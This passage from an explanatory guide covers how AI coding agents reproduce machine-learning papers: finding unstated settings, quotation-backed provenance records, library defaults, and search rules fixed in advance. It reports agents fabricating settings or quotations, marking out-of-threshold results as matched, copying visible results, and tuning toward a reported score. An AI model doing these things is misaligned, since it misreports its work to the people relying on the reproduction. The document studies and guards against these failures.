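*IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find a gap in a method by reading its description. The researchers assembled 660 descriptions with one important gap each. In 163 of them, someone implementing or reproducing a published method had run into the gap, and a GitHub discussion or reproducibility report recorded the answer. The researchers created the other 497 by removing or altering one detail in a complete description.

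Thirteen models had to judge whether a description was complete and find the gap in an incomplete one. They were then told what the gap was and had to write a question or search instruction to fill it. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, did best on all three tasks. The results below are for that model on the real gaps.

The model judged completeness correctly in 67.5% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. It accepted 31% of the incomplete descriptions as complete and rejected 34% of the complete ones. One description of a neural network omitted a function that the original method applies to its attention scores, which determine how much weight each input gets. The model called this description complete. The formula still looked plausible without the function, as a training recipe does when its weight decay is left out.

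The model scored only 9.6% for finding the gap, but this measure is strict. The model had to describe the right gap and assign it to the correct broad category, out of three, and the correct narrower category, out of ten. It described the right gap in 26 of the 163 cases (16.0%), but also got both categories right in only seven cases (4.3%). Ma and colleagues averaged the success rates over the narrower categories, so that rare ones counted as much as common ones, which raised the score to 9.6%.

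When asked to describe the gap without any categories, the model found 40.5% of the gaps. Having to classify the gap seems to have made it harder to find. The higher figure is more relevant to reproduction, where an agent doesn't need the categories, but the model still missed most of the gaps.

Asking the same open question repeatedly helped little. When the model made five attempts, with the categories required again, it named the right gap at least once in 23.3% of cases. When it had to pick the best of its five answers, it was right in 8.0% of cases, half the rate for a single attempt.

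The model wrote a useful question or search instruction in 13.6% of cases when it had to find the gap itself, and in 80.6% when the researchers specified the gap (both figures are averages over the categories). *Ambig-SWE*, a study of software agents, reports similar results. Models had trouble distinguishing incomplete instructions from complete ones, but they obtained the information they needed when they did interact with the user.

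An inventory gives a model less help than Ma and colleagues did when they revealed the gap. It directs the model to every setting, but the model must still work out which ones the paper doesn't specify. Ma and colleagues didn't test an inventory, so their results suggest that one could help but don't show how much.

Even when a gap was evident, the model's questions sometimes didn't cover all the missing information. In one case, it asked which of two inputs should receive some extra variables, but not about a second setting that one of the choices would require. An inventory can be incomplete in the same way if nobody adds the entries that depend on earlier choices.

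For 50 of the real gaps, Ma and colleagues also had the model write a full specification with and without the missing information. Human reviewers judged only 14% of the specifications ready to implement when the model lacked that information, compared with 98% when it had been given the answer.

A smaller test took 20 of the artificial gaps and also ran the resulting code. Without the missing detail, 70% of the programs ran but only 30% implemented the method as intended. With the detail, 95% ran and 90% implemented it as intended. A successful run is therefore poor evidence that the agent filled the gap correctly.

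Models can also fail to find details that are in the paper. In another test with 20 artificial gaps, the model was told what was missing and could search a paper that contained the answer. It recovered the full detail in nine cases and cited a supporting passage in only five of those. An "unresolved" entry can therefore mean that the search failed, so it is worth searching again with different terms before choosing a value.

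These results are weak evidence about ordinary hyperparameters, because Ma and colleagues deliberately excluded them. They counted a gap only if it left part of the core method undecided, and they give a missing batch size as an example of a gap to reject. The weight decay, seed and clipping threshold of the invented paper would probably not have counted either. Such settings should be easier to find with an inventory, because papers share most of them and a standard list can cover them. Most of the gaps in *IdeaAmbig* are specific to one method, so no standard list would include them.

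### The audit labels of the paper2code skill

At least one tool for coding agents, paper2code, already includes a step of this kind. It is a skill, meaning a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular type of task. It shares its name with the paper by Seo and colleagues but is a separate project. The Open Skill Index lists its source as the paper2code repository under the GitHub account PrathamLearnsToCode.

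The skill's main instruction file makes the agent carry out an "ambiguity audit" before it writes any code. The agent goes through every detail that matters for the implementation and classifies it as specified, partially specified or unspecified. The generated code and configuration use two further labels, which *Turn ArXiv Papers into Citation-Anchored Code*, a third-party summary of the skill, defines along with the rest. They correspond only roughly to the five statuses:

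| Label | Meaning in the skill | Corresponding status |
|---|---|---|
| SPECIFIED | The paper gives the detail explicitly | Stated |
| PARTIALLY_SPECIFIED | The paper is ambiguous, and the agent quotes it and explains its choice | Assumed, with the quotation attached |
| UNSPECIFIED | The paper omits the detail, and the agent uses a default and lists alternatives | Unresolved during the audit, assumed once the agent picks the default |
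| ASSUMPTION | The agent infers the detail from context and explains why | Assumed, or derived if a recorded formula gives the value |
| FROM_OFFICIAL_CODE | The detail comes from the authors' code | Borrowed |

There is no separate label for derived values or values borrowed from cited works, so the agent would have to decide how to label the 1,173 training steps in the invented paper. Listing the alternatives is a useful addition, though, because it gives people something to try first if the result doesn't match.

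The skill's normal mode is also too narrow for reproducing a whole experiment. It covers the paper's core contribution and includes training code only if that contribution concerns training. A "full" mode adds training, data and evaluation code. According to the third-party summary, though, the skill supplies only a skeleton for loading data and doesn't download datasets, so it leaves much of the data work undone, and this is the area where Liu and colleagues found the worst coverage.

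Neither the instruction file nor the listings include a measurement of whether the audit reduces fabricated settings. According to a registry entry for the skill, the repository includes two worked examples, each with a review of what the agent got right. One uses the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and the other uses an influential paper on image generation. Both papers are so well known that a model has probably seen many implementations of them in training, which makes them an easy test.

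The labels can also be wrong. A guide to the skill on Implexa shows sample output for the Transformer paper. A comment in the code cites section 3.1 for a formula that applies a normalisation step after each sub-layer of the network. The accompanying notes quote the same section as placing the step before each sub-layer, and label the choice as partially specified. Both versions have a label and a source, so a reader would have to check the paper to find out which is right.

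## Tying each value to a passage in the paper

Once the inventory has separated the settings that the paper seems to state from those it leaves out, the agent has to show where each stated value comes from. A "stated" label is weak evidence, because an agent that invents a weight decay can give it the same label. If the agent cites only a section number, as in the paper2code skill's comments, the reader has to search the section for the value. An exact quotation is more useful because a program can search the paper for it.

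### What a provenance record contains

A full provenance record has eight fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Key | The setting's name in the configuration |
| Value | The value in the form that the program uses, or null |
| Unit | What the number counts or measures, such as steps, epochs or tokens |
| Experiment | The experiment in the paper to which the value belongs |
| Quotation | The exact words of the supporting passage |
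| Location | The section, table cell, caption or footnote that contains the passage |
| Status | Stated, derived, borrowed, assumed or unresolved |
| Formula | For a derived value, the calculation, with its inputs named by key |

The unit matters for the invented paper's warm-up because a bare 6 could mean 6% of the steps, six steps or six epochs. Training libraries also differ in whether they take warm-up as a fraction or a number of steps.

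The experiment field is for papers that report more than one experiment. The reproduction system in *RePro* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) similarly splits each requirement it extracts into a fact, such as a hyperparameter's value, and a scope, such as the dataset the fact applies to.

The quotation should include both the setting's name and its value. "3 × 10^-5" alone might match a sentence about something else, and a whole paragraph would contain too many other numbers.

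Suppose section 4.1 of the invented paper contains the sentence "We train with AdamW at a peak learning rate of 3 × 10^-5." These are the records for a stated, a derived and an unresolved setting:

```yaml
- key: optimizer.peak_learning_rate
  value: 3.0e-5
  unit: null
  experiment: main fine-tuning run
  quotation: "AdamW at a peak learning rate of 3 × 10^-5"
  location: section 4.1, second paragraph
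  status: stated
  formula: null

- key: training.total_steps
  value: 1173
  unit: steps
  experiment: main fine-tuning run
  quotation: null
  location: null
  status: derived
  formula: training.epochs * ceil(data.train_examples / training.total_batch_size)

- key: data.max_sequence_length
  value: null
  unit: tokens
  experiment: main fine-tuning run
  quotation: null
  location: null
  status: unresolved
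  formula: null
```

(The learning rate has a decimal point because PyYAML, a common Python library for reading YAML, treats `3e-5` as text.)

The number of steps has no quotation because the figure 1,173 does not appear in the paper. The formula calculates it from the number of epochs, the number of examples and the total batch size, and rounds the result up with `ceil`. The records for those three values each have a quotation.

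A value borrowed from another source uses the same fields, but its quotation and location refer to that source. The records can go in the same file as the inventory.

### Why values must be allowed to stay empty

If a record must have a value, the agent may invent one, just as it may when a configuration schema is strict. If the record must also have a quotation, the agent may make that up too, or attach a real passage that doesn't support the number. Allowing null avoids this. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, extracts information from papers with a prompt that instructs the model to enter null for anything the paper doesn't state explicitly, infer nothing, and copy numbers exactly.

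However, null can be ambiguous. In the same prompt, the GPU memory field is null if the experiment doesn't need any, so null can mean either "not stated" or "not needed". Training configurations have a similar problem, because a null gradient-clipping threshold often turns clipping off. The status field removes the ambiguity. A null threshold with the status "stated" means the paper reports using no clipping, and one with the status "unresolved" means nobody has found or chosen a value.

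Empty fields are common. In *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to collect 18,127 test results for language models from 1,737 papers, along with the settings behind them. About half of the records have no value for the number of worked examples in the prompt, and 30% have no prompting method. The dataset marks these gaps explicitly. Park and colleagues suggest that an unreported setting probably means the researchers used the default. That may often be true, but anyone who fills in the default for that reason should label it as assumed.

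### How to check a record

A program can do most of the checking if it has a stored copy of the paper's text:

1. Find the quotation in the stored text. Before comparing them, replace each run of spaces and line breaks with one space, rejoin words that a line break has split, and replace ligatures (single characters that stand for letter pairs such as "fi") with ordinary letters.
2. Find the value in the quotation. Convert all numbers to one form first, so that 3e-5, 0.00003 and 3 × 10^-5 count as equal, as do "three" and 3, and 6% and 0.06.
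3. Confirm the experiment. Read the heading, the caption and the surrounding sentences to see which experiment the passage describes.
4. Recompute each derived value from its formula and the current values of its inputs.
5. Reject or relabel any value that fails.

Careless normalisation can introduce errors. The standard Unicode method for replacing ligatures also flattens superscripts, which turns 10⁻⁵ into "10−5", so the program has to read this as a power, not a subtraction. Mathematical symbols also need care. Saier and colleagues found that language models sometimes rewrote the LaTeX command for lambda as the Greek letter, even when told to copy the text exactly. An exact string search would then report a correct quotation as missing.

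The second step should compare complete numbers rather than strings of characters, or a value of 3 would match the "3" in "32". It should also check that the quotation names the setting with one of the inventory's search terms. Otherwise a clipping threshold of 1.0 could pass with almost any sentence that contains a 1.

The agent would need a quotation to present the weight decay of 0.01 in the invented paper's careless configuration as stated. A made-up sentence would fail the first step, and the real sentence about AdamW would fail the second because it doesn't contain 0.01. The sequence length of 512 and the seed of 42 would fail in the same way. But the linear decay could pass both steps with the quotation "linear warm-up over 6% of the steps", and only someone who read the passage would notice the mistake.

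When a record fails, the agent can look again for a supporting passage. If it finds none, it marks the value as unresolved, or as assumed if it keeps the value and says so. The agent shouldn't just search for any passage that fits the number it already has. Zhou and colleagues' system does look for support after extraction. It retrieves the three paragraphs closest in meaning to each item, and a language model picks the sentences that match best. This search returns paragraphs even when none of them supports the item, so the passage still needs to be checked.

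Zhou and colleagues' full system scored 62.6% on a version of PaperBench that grades only the code, compared with 49.6% for the best earlier system using the same model. The system also revises its code repeatedly against the extracted requirements, so the score doesn't show how much the links to the paper contributed.

### Errors that pass the check

A real quotation may describe a different experiment from the one being reproduced. If the side study in the invented paper used a learning rate of 1e-4, a sentence from that study would pass the first two steps. Only the third step could catch the error, and it depends on judgement. Tables make that judgement harder because, as Liu and colleagues note, papers usually collect hyperparameters in an appendix table, where it is often unclear which row belongs to which experiment.

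*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) reports related errors when agents extracted requirements from 30 machine learning papers. Human reviewers rejected about 17% of the extracted items and revised many more. The agents sometimes treated methods from cited work as the paper's own, and sometimes listed results as settings. For example, an agent extracted accuracy figures from the results tables of a paper on image and video segmentation, even though the instructions excluded results. These figures do appear in the paper, so searching for them would not reveal the error.

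The 17% includes correct details that the reviewers removed because they didn't suit the benchmark, so it is not an error rate for values. In one case, the reviewers deleted four requirements because the sampling procedure they described came from an earlier work, although the paper used the same procedure. A reproduction might still need those details, and its records would label them as borrowed. The review took one to two hours per paper, a rough guide to how long careful human checking takes.

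Converting a PDF to text can also move or change a value before the agent sees it. A PDF mainly stores where characters go on the page, so the parser doing the conversion has to work out each cell's row and column. Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, tested 21 parsers on 451 tables from research papers. A language model whose scores closely tracked human ratings graded the output from 0 to 10. The parsers' averages ranged from 2.10 to 9.55, and even the best ones altered some values and linked some cells to the wrong headers. The errors included a lost decimal point, which turned 1.12 into 112, and a dropped minus sign. *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025) also identifies merged cells and nested headers as causes of misaligned data.

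The check can't detect these errors if it searches the same converted text that the agent read. If the parser shifts a column and puts the side study's 1e-4 under the main run, the quotation, the value and the column heading will seem to agree. Comparing the record with an image of the page would expose the mistake. If the paper's LaTeX source is available, the agent can avoid PDF conversion, as Park and colleagues did.

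A paper may also give several values where the program needs one. Suppose the invented paper said "We tried weight decays of 0, 0.01 and 0.1" without naming the one used for the main run. A record with 0.01 would pass, since the number is in the quotation, but the paper supports the other two equally well. The record should keep all three options and leave the value unresolved until someone chooses. It should then mark the chosen value as assumed and attach the quotation to show what the paper says.

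Settings that appear only in a figure cause the opposite problem, because the check can reject a correct value. If a plot in the invented paper showed the learning rate falling along a cosine curve, there might be no sentence to quote. The agent can give the figure as the location, quote the caption and ask a person or a model that can read images to confirm the curve's shape. A number printed in the figure can count as stated, but one estimated from the height of a curve is better labelled as assumed, with a note on how the agent read it. This is especially true for older or scanned figures, whose axes can be illegible.

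### How accurately models extract settings

Saier and colleagues made hyperparameter extraction a separate task in *HyperPIE*. A model had to find research artifacts (such as methods, models and datasets), parameters, values and contexts in a paragraph, then link each parameter to its artifact, each value to its parameter and each context to its value. Annotators marked 1,971 of these items and 614 links between them in 444 paragraphs from papers in machine learning and related fields. The task covered running text but not tables, graphs or code.

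The researchers' best system used small language models trained on the labelled paragraphs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds, was 79.0% for finding items but only 38.8% for linking them. It never identified a context, the item that best matches the experiment field, though contexts were rare in the data.

Saier and colleagues also tested five large language models, including GPT-3.5, with output in either YAML or JSON. They report that YAML raised the F1 score for finding items by an average of 5.5 percentage points. However, their results table lists one gain as 0.4 points, although the scores beside it, 39.6% and 44.0%, differ by 4.4. Correcting this raises the average to about 6.1 points, with gains ranging from 1.6 to 10.8. They had expected YAML to help because it needs fewer brackets and quotation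 marks, which can clash with characters in the text. But the 4.4-point gain came from the one set-up where a formal grammar prevented invalid output, so formatting errors can't explain all of the advantage. Fabricated items, which weren't in the paragraph, were slightly more common with YAML than with JSON.

Later models do much better, but settings can still be harder to extract than results. Park and colleagues had two doctoral students check 40 of the records that GPT-4o had extracted. The reported result was correct in 98.8% of cases, the number of worked examples in 95% and the prompting method in 86.3%. An empty field counted as correct if the paper didn't give the information, so the 95% suggests that the model could usually identify missing information when it was able to leave a field empty.

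None of these figures measures how well a quotation protects against a wrong value. *ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026) requires literal quotations when its system maps a paper's methods and experiments. It reports the system's accuracy at judging reproducibility (61% on three benchmarks), but not how often the quotations support the extracted details.

The most direct evidence comes from physics. Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues (2026), in *TASCopilot*, used a fairly small open model, Gemma 4 26B, to extract facts about materials, instruments and experimental conditions from 33 papers on neutron scattering. Two of the researchers reviewed 334 of the 492 facts, starting with those that a program had flagged for citation problems. The model had marked 268 of the reviewed facts as supported:

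| Reviewers' verdict on facts marked as supported | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value with a sound quotation | 186 | 69% |
| Correct value with a defective quotation | 27 | 10% |
| Value wrong, too vague or unsupported by the quotation | 55 | 21% |

The defective quotations included paraphrases, separate fragments joined together, and text attributed to the wrong part of the paper. The reviewers confirmed 18 of the 19 cases in which the model reported finding nothing. However, the model saw only selected parts of each paper, so the missing facts could have been elsewhere in it.

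Jacobson and colleagues also tested a program that searched the paper for each quotation. It flagged 36 of the reviewed facts, and reviewers had found fault with 30 of those. However, it caught only 11 of the 69 facts with a bad value. Asking the same model in a separate step whether the passage supported the value caught 32 of the 69, but also flagged 30 of the 224 correct facts. The quotation search therefore takes little computation and is fairly reliable when it reports a problem, but a quotation that passes it needs further checking.

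The researchers then rewrote the extraction prompt to require a short exact quotation for every fact and to treat any fact without one as ambiguous. The new prompt also asked the model to list one fact per item, keep temperature ranges whole and record which material each fact concerned. In a random sample of 59 facts that the model marked as supported, 56 (95%) had a correct value and a sound quotation. Of the other three, two were in the wrong field and one had a correct value but a quotation in which a decimal point had become a colon.

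The improvement from 69% to 95% overstates the effect of the new prompt, because the earlier review deliberately started with suspicious facts. The prompt also changed in several ways at once, so the exact quotations may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, 95% is encouraging for a model of this size. At that rate, a configuration with 20 stated values would still average about one bad record.

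### The Paper-replication workflow

In July 2026, Hans and Bilionis published Paper-replication, a workflow that keeps provenance records for results. It includes instructions for a coding agent, as well as programs that create and check the agent's records.

The agent starts by listing the paper's LaTeX files, appendices, figures and data references. It records hashes of the source, figures and page images. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes it, so the hashes show whether the source has changed since the work began. A program can also use them to detect when the agent submits an exact copy of a figure from the paper as its own result, but they can't reliably detect an altered copy.

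The agent then lists its targets, the results it will try to reproduce. For each one, it notes where the claim appears in the paper, what output it needs and how it will judge the match. It works on one target at a time.

A recording program saves the command, start and finish times, errors and output hashes of every substantial run, including failed ones. A provenance record links each result to the code file, the configuration file, the seed and the passages or equations that justify the method. It also contains hashes of the result, the code and the configuration, so any later change to the configuration is detectable.

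For the invented paper, a reader could follow these links from the reproduced accuracy to the configuration file and then to section 4.1. But the links connect a result to a whole file and a set of passages, not each value to its own passage, so a properly linked configuration could still contain a fabricated weight decay. The checking programs confirm that the links exist and are consistent, but they don't check whether a passage supports a particular value. Under the workflow, the agent is supposed to record missing details as assumptions, so this would happen only if the agent didn't follow its instructions. Adding a record for each setting would make such a failure easier to find.

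Hans and Bilionis tested the workflow with GPT-5.4, with three runs per paper. The agent counted 158 matches by its own rules. They also compared 39 numerical results with thresholds based on the accuracy reported in the papers, and 37 were within them. The agent had marked the other two as matched as well, although one had an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1%, and the other 16.4% against a threshold of 10%.

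Detailed records didn't make the runs agree closely. The error for one coefficient was 7.3% in one run, 0.14% in another and 0.014% in the third. The paper gave neither the seed nor the sampled training points, so each run had to choose its own.

The evaluation doesn't isolate the effect of provenance. Hans and Bilionis acknowledge that they ran no comparisons without the workflow. Even that comparison wouldn't isolate the effect, because removing the workflow would also remove its target list and completion checks. A direct test would be to run the same agent on the same papers with and without the requirement to link values to passages, and count the fabricated settings in the resulting configurations.

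## Choosing values for settings the paper does not state

After the agent has listed and checked the stated values, the invented paper still has five unresolved settings, and the program needs a value for each. Most papers leave something to choose. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce 13 astrophysics papers from *Nature*, 11 of which had at least one problem that left more than one possible path from the data to the result.

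### Where a missing value can come from

The agent should start with the sources closest to the original experiment:

| Source | When to use it | Cost | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' code | The rules allow it | The run no longer tests whether the paper's description is sufficient | Borrowed |
| A cited paper | The source paper states that it follows that work | Time to find the value, and a risk that the authors changed it | Borrowed |
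| A reply from the authors | The setting may matter and the work can wait | Days or weeks, perhaps with no answer | Borrowed, with the reply quoted |
| The library's default at the paper's date | The paper names the library, or the code must use one anyway | A search through old documentation | Assumed |
| The convention of the field | Several similar papers use the same value | Time to read them, and a risk that this paper was an exception | Assumed |
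| A small search | The setting probably matters and there are validation data | Extra training runs | Assumed, with the search attached |
| None | Any choice would change what the experiment measures, or the alternatives cost too much to run | No result | Unresolved |

The rules of a reproduction sometimes exclude the first source, the original code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, withhold it from their agents to test whether a paper's description of its methods is enough to reproduce the results.

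A reply from the authors may take weeks, so it makes sense to write to them early and carry on with other work. Asking for the original configuration file or training log is better than asking for one number, which the authors might misremember.

A library default or a convention counts as an assumed value even if it is documented, because the documentation shows only what the library does or what other researchers did. A value from a cited paper is also assumed unless the source paper states that it follows the cited one.

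Stopping to ask about a missing setting is justified less often than choosing a value. Suppose a paper reports accuracy on a dataset with two test sets but doesn't state which one it used. The choice determines what the reproduced number measures, so the agent should ask, and leave the setting unresolved if nobody answers. A missing weight decay is less serious, because the program measures the same thing with any reasonable value.

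### Two defaults for the weight decay

Suppose the invented paper has no released code and cites no earlier work for its training procedure, and questions about the setting went unanswered. The next source is the library default, but there are at least two. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* gives AdamW a default weight decay of 0.01. Many researchers fine-tune models with the Trainer, a ready-made training program in Hugging Face's Transformers library. It also uses AdamW by default, but with a weight decay of 0, according to Hugging Face's *Trainer* documentation.

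"AdamW with the default weight decay" therefore describes two experiments. In PyTorch's version, each step first changes every weight θ to

θ − γλθ,

where γ is the current learning rate and λ is the weight decay. At the invented paper's peak learning rate, one step removes 0.00003 × 0.01, or 0.00003%, of each weight. If the learning rate stays at its peak after warm-up, the 1,173 steps remove about 0.034% in total. If it falls to zero in a straight line, they remove about 0.018%. With the Trainer's default they remove nothing. The difference is so small that it probably matters little here, but it grows with the learning rate and the number of steps.

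Even if the authors mentioned that they used the Trainer, the weight decay would remain uncertain. They could have arrived at any of these set-ups:

- They left the setting alone, and the weight decay was 0.
- They copied the example in Hugging Face's *Optimizers and schedulers* guide, which sets it to 0.01. The Trainer then applies it to all layers except biases and the weights of normalisation layers.
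- They created PyTorch's optimizer themselves and passed it to the Trainer, which skips the Trainer's own optimizer set-up. In the guide's example of this, the code gives only a learning rate, so PyTorch's 0.01 applies to every weight, including the biases.

The careless configuration from earlier happens to fit the third case. Its linear schedule, clipping threshold of 1.0 and seed of 42 are all Trainer defaults, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Its weight decay of 0.01 is PyTorch's default. The configuration is therefore one of several plausible sets of defaults.

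If a paper reports using AdamW, that doesn't necessarily mean its authors chose a nonzero weight decay. The Trainer uses AdamW with a weight decay of 0 by default, so authors can accurately report AdamW without having thought about weight decay. Authors who deliberately chose AdamW may have wanted some weight decay, because without it AdamW should give the same results as the older optimizer Adam, as a user pointed out in the forum thread *Does the default weight_decay of 0.0 in transformers.AdamW make sense?*

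The thread concerned an AdamW class formerly in Hugging Face's library. Someone replied that its default weight decay should probably be 0.01, but that changing it without warning would break existing code. Papers from before and after such a change would also have different defaults, so the agent should look up the default at the paper's date. PyTorch's default seems to have been stable, since an older version of its AdamW page also gives 0.01.

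The same weight decay value can also have different effects in different libraries. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.optim.decoupled_weight_decay* defines a variant of AdamW with a default weight decay of 0.00001. Unlike PyTorch's AdamW, it doesn't multiply the weight decay by the learning rate, so at the invented paper's peak learning rate its default shrinks the weights about 33 times as fast as PyTorch's 0.01. Copying 0.01 into MosaicML's version would remove 1% of every weight at each step at the peak, enough to halve the weights in 69 steps if the gradient updates didn't counteract it. The record should therefore name the library and its version.

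The invented paper names no library. If the agent writes its program in PyTorch, it can reasonably choose 0.01 and list 0 as the alternative:

```yaml
- key: optimizer.weight_decay
  value: 0.01
  unit: null
  experiment: main fine-tuning run
  quotation: null
  location: null
  status: assumed
  formula: null
  reason: PyTorch AdamW default; the paper names no library
  applies_to: all weights, including biases
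  alternatives: [0.0]  # Hugging Face Trainer default
```

The last three fields are additions to the standard record.

### When the paper and the code disagree

A paper's code can fill a gap, but it can also contradict a value the paper states. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real discrepancies between 72 papers and their code, drawn from GitHub issues and reproducibility reports. In 55% of them, the code did something different from what the paper described. In the rest, either the paper omitted an important part of the code or the code lacked a step the paper described. In one case, the code applied a function that limits two quantities to values between 0 and 1, and the paper didn't mention it.

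These counts probably understate conflicts over ordinary settings. Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded differences in default hyperparameters if a user could set the paper's values in a configuration file or on the command line. An agent that runs such code with its defaults would still use the wrong values.

When a paper and its code conflict, the reason affects which is closer to the original run. Baumgärtner and Gurevych list several possible reasons, including that the paper's authors simplified the text for readability or changed the code without updating the paper. If the text was simplified, the code is the better guide. If the code changed after publication, the paper may be the better guide, but a version of the code from around the paper's date would be better still, so the agent should look for one.

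When a paper and its released code disagree, the value to use depends on the aim of the reproduction. Suppose a paper gives a peak learning rate of 3e-5, but its released script uses 5e-5. To test whether the paper's description leads to the reported result, the agent should use 3e-5 and label it as stated. To recover the reported number, it should try 5e-5 first and label it as borrowed. The record should include both values in either case. If the budget allows, running both is more informative, because a match with only the script's value suggests that the paper contains an error.

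Evaluations of agents differ on whether the paper or the code is the standard. Kohler and colleagues treat the publication as the source of truth and count a contradiction between paper and code as a human error, separate from the agent's errors. In a test in *AutoReproduce* (Zhao, Sang and colleagues, 2026), human graders treat the reference code as the absolute standard, so an agent that faithfully follows the paper can lose marks if the code differs.

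### Looking for unwritten practice in related papers

AutoReproduce is also the clearest example of a system that looks for missing details in the literature around a paper. Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers in a field share habits, such as ways of processing data, that they rarely write down. Their system looks for these habits in what they call the paper lineage:

1. One agent reads the source paper and picks the three most relevant works from its references. It gives priority to the methods that the paper compares itself with and avoids works that almost everyone cites.
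2. The agent downloads and summarises the three papers and looks for links to their code.
3. A second agent selects the files that seem useful for the experiment.
4. The system pairs each summary with the selected code and uses the pairs as examples when it writes the new program. If a paper has no public code, it uses the summary alone.

The researchers tested the system with and without this step:

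| Test | Without lineage | With lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the code-only version of PaperBench, with o3-mini | 44.1% | 48.5% |
| Agreement with the paper and reference code on 13 papers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.15 | 69.97 |
| Gap between the program's result and the reference result on the same 13 papers (lower is better) | 39.59% | 31.62% |

All three measures improved, but the gain in the last could come from better settings, from fewer crashes or from chance. Zhao and colleagues count a program that doesn't run as a gap of 100%. With 13 papers, one program that goes from crashing to a perfect result lowers the average gap by 7.7 points, almost the whole improvement of 8.0. They ran this comparison only once per paper and don't report how many programs ran without the lineage step.

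Human graders also scored the programs' parameters, including model dimensions and training settings, out of 5. With o3-mini, AutoReproduce averaged 3.73 and PaperCoder 3.46. The systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lineage step either. The graders' comments suggest that the related papers didn't fill every gap. Zhao and colleagues report that missing training details often prevented a precise reproduction, especially details of how the learning rate falls during training, which the invented paper also omits.

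The agent may import settings that belong to another paper. Suppose the main competing method in the invented paper came from a paper that trained a much larger model with a weight decay of 0.1. That paper's code would be a natural example to copy, and 0.1 would look like standard practice in the field. The agent can also choose the wrong papers to consult. Experts chose five suitable references for each source paper, and the agent's three picks included the experts' top choice 77% of the time.

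The lineage step gives the coding agent summaries and whole files, so the agent can copy a value into the new program without noting where it came from. Zhao and colleagues didn't count how often this step introduced a wrong setting. Their results still support reading related work before using a library default, provided that the agent uses related papers only for settings that the source paper leaves out, records which paper each value came from, and lists the alternatives if the papers disagree. One related paper is weak evidence of a convention, and three papers that share an author or a code base are not much stronger evidence.

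### Why tuning to the reported score proves little

If an agent that knows the paper's result tries combinations of the missing values until its score matches, the match is no longer good evidence that the program is correct, even though the final configuration looks like a successful reproduction.

Suppose the invented paper reports 84.2% accuracy, and the agent counts any score within 0.1 percentage points as a match. Different choices for the missing settings make the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A correct program averages 84.2%, while one with a bug averages 83.7%. If the scores follow a normal distribution and each try is independent, the chances of at least one match are:

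| Program | One try | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 99% |
| With the bug | 9% | 85% |

A match on the first try is about twice as likely with the correct program as with a buggy one, so it is modest evidence that there is no bug. A match within 20 tries is only about 1.2 times as likely. These figures are made up, but the ratio approaches 1 with more tries whenever both programs have some chance of a match on each try. The agent has also used the test data to choose its settings, so the final score no longer measures how well the model does on new data.

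Matching the reported result also doesn't show that the agent has found the original values. Several combinations may give 84.2%, and a wrong weight decay can compensate for a wrong schedule.

Kohler and colleagues prevent this kind of tuning by hiding the results. One language model writes a description of the paper's methods that leaves out the numerical results. The agent receives this description, the original data and empty copies of the results tables, then writes a program to fill the tables in. When earlier versions of the system showed agents the results, they often copied them. The researchers also check whether an agent opened forbidden files or typed in results that its program should have calculated.

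Agents could still reproduce many results that were hidden from them. On 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced with the original code, the three best agents got the sign of a coefficient right about 85–91% of the time. For the best agent, over 80% of coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the original estimates. Most of these analyses probably have fewer arbitrary settings than a neural network's training run, so the rates may not carry over to machine learning. Another drawback of the approach is that the methods description sometimes left out details the agent needed.

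### A search with rules fixed in advance

Searching for a missing value is sound if the paper's test result plays no part in the choice. For the invented paper, the agent could proceed as follows:

1. List the options. Two weight decays (0 and 0.01), three schedules (constant, linear and cosine) and two clipping settings (none and 1.0) make 12 combinations. The sequence length and seed stay at assumed values.
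2. Write down the budget of 12 runs and the rule for choosing the winner before the first run starts.
3. Set aside 5,000 of the 100,000 training examples as validation data, unless the dataset already has a validation set. Each run then has 372 steps per epoch and 1,116 in all.
4. Choose the combination with the highest validation accuracy.
5. Train that combination on all 100,000 examples with three new seeds, and test each model once.
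6. Report all 15 runs, including any that crashed.

If the test result is 83.6%, the agent reports 83.6%. Extending the search at that point because the paper's result is 84.2% would bring back the original problem. The agent can still investigate the difference, but it should report any further runs separately.

A search over the unstated settings finds values that work well, which may not be the original ones. The values are therefore still assumed, and the reproduction might even get better results than the paper. If the paper claims that its method outperforms another, the other method needs a search of the same size, because extra tuning could otherwise create or exaggerate the advantage.

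Reporting every run lets readers see how many attempts preceded the result. Current systems often release too little for readers to tell, because code alone doesn't show the number of runs. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that 83% of the research-agent systems it covers release code, but only 38% release seeds and execution traces.

### Running several reasonable choices

When there is no good reason to prefer one value, the agent can run every reasonable combination of values and report the spread of results, a method known as multiverse analysis. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, used AI agents to do this for ten published studies in management, finance and economics.

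In one study, 150 Claude agents independently analysed the same stock market data. Their results often differed because they made different reasonable choices. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. The choices also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Sonnet used one kind of statistic, and all of those running Opus used another. A choice that a model presents as the convention of a field may therefore partly reflect that model's own tendencies.

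For the ten published studies, Gao and Xiao divided the work among several agents:

1. One agent drafts a configuration file, and a person reviews it before the run.
2. Another agent reproduces the published estimates. The process stops if this fails.
3. A third lists the choices that a researcher could make, without judging them. It found 138 to 266 options per paper.
4. A separate agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It also selects the combinations to run and the statistical test to use, all before anyone has seen a new estimate.
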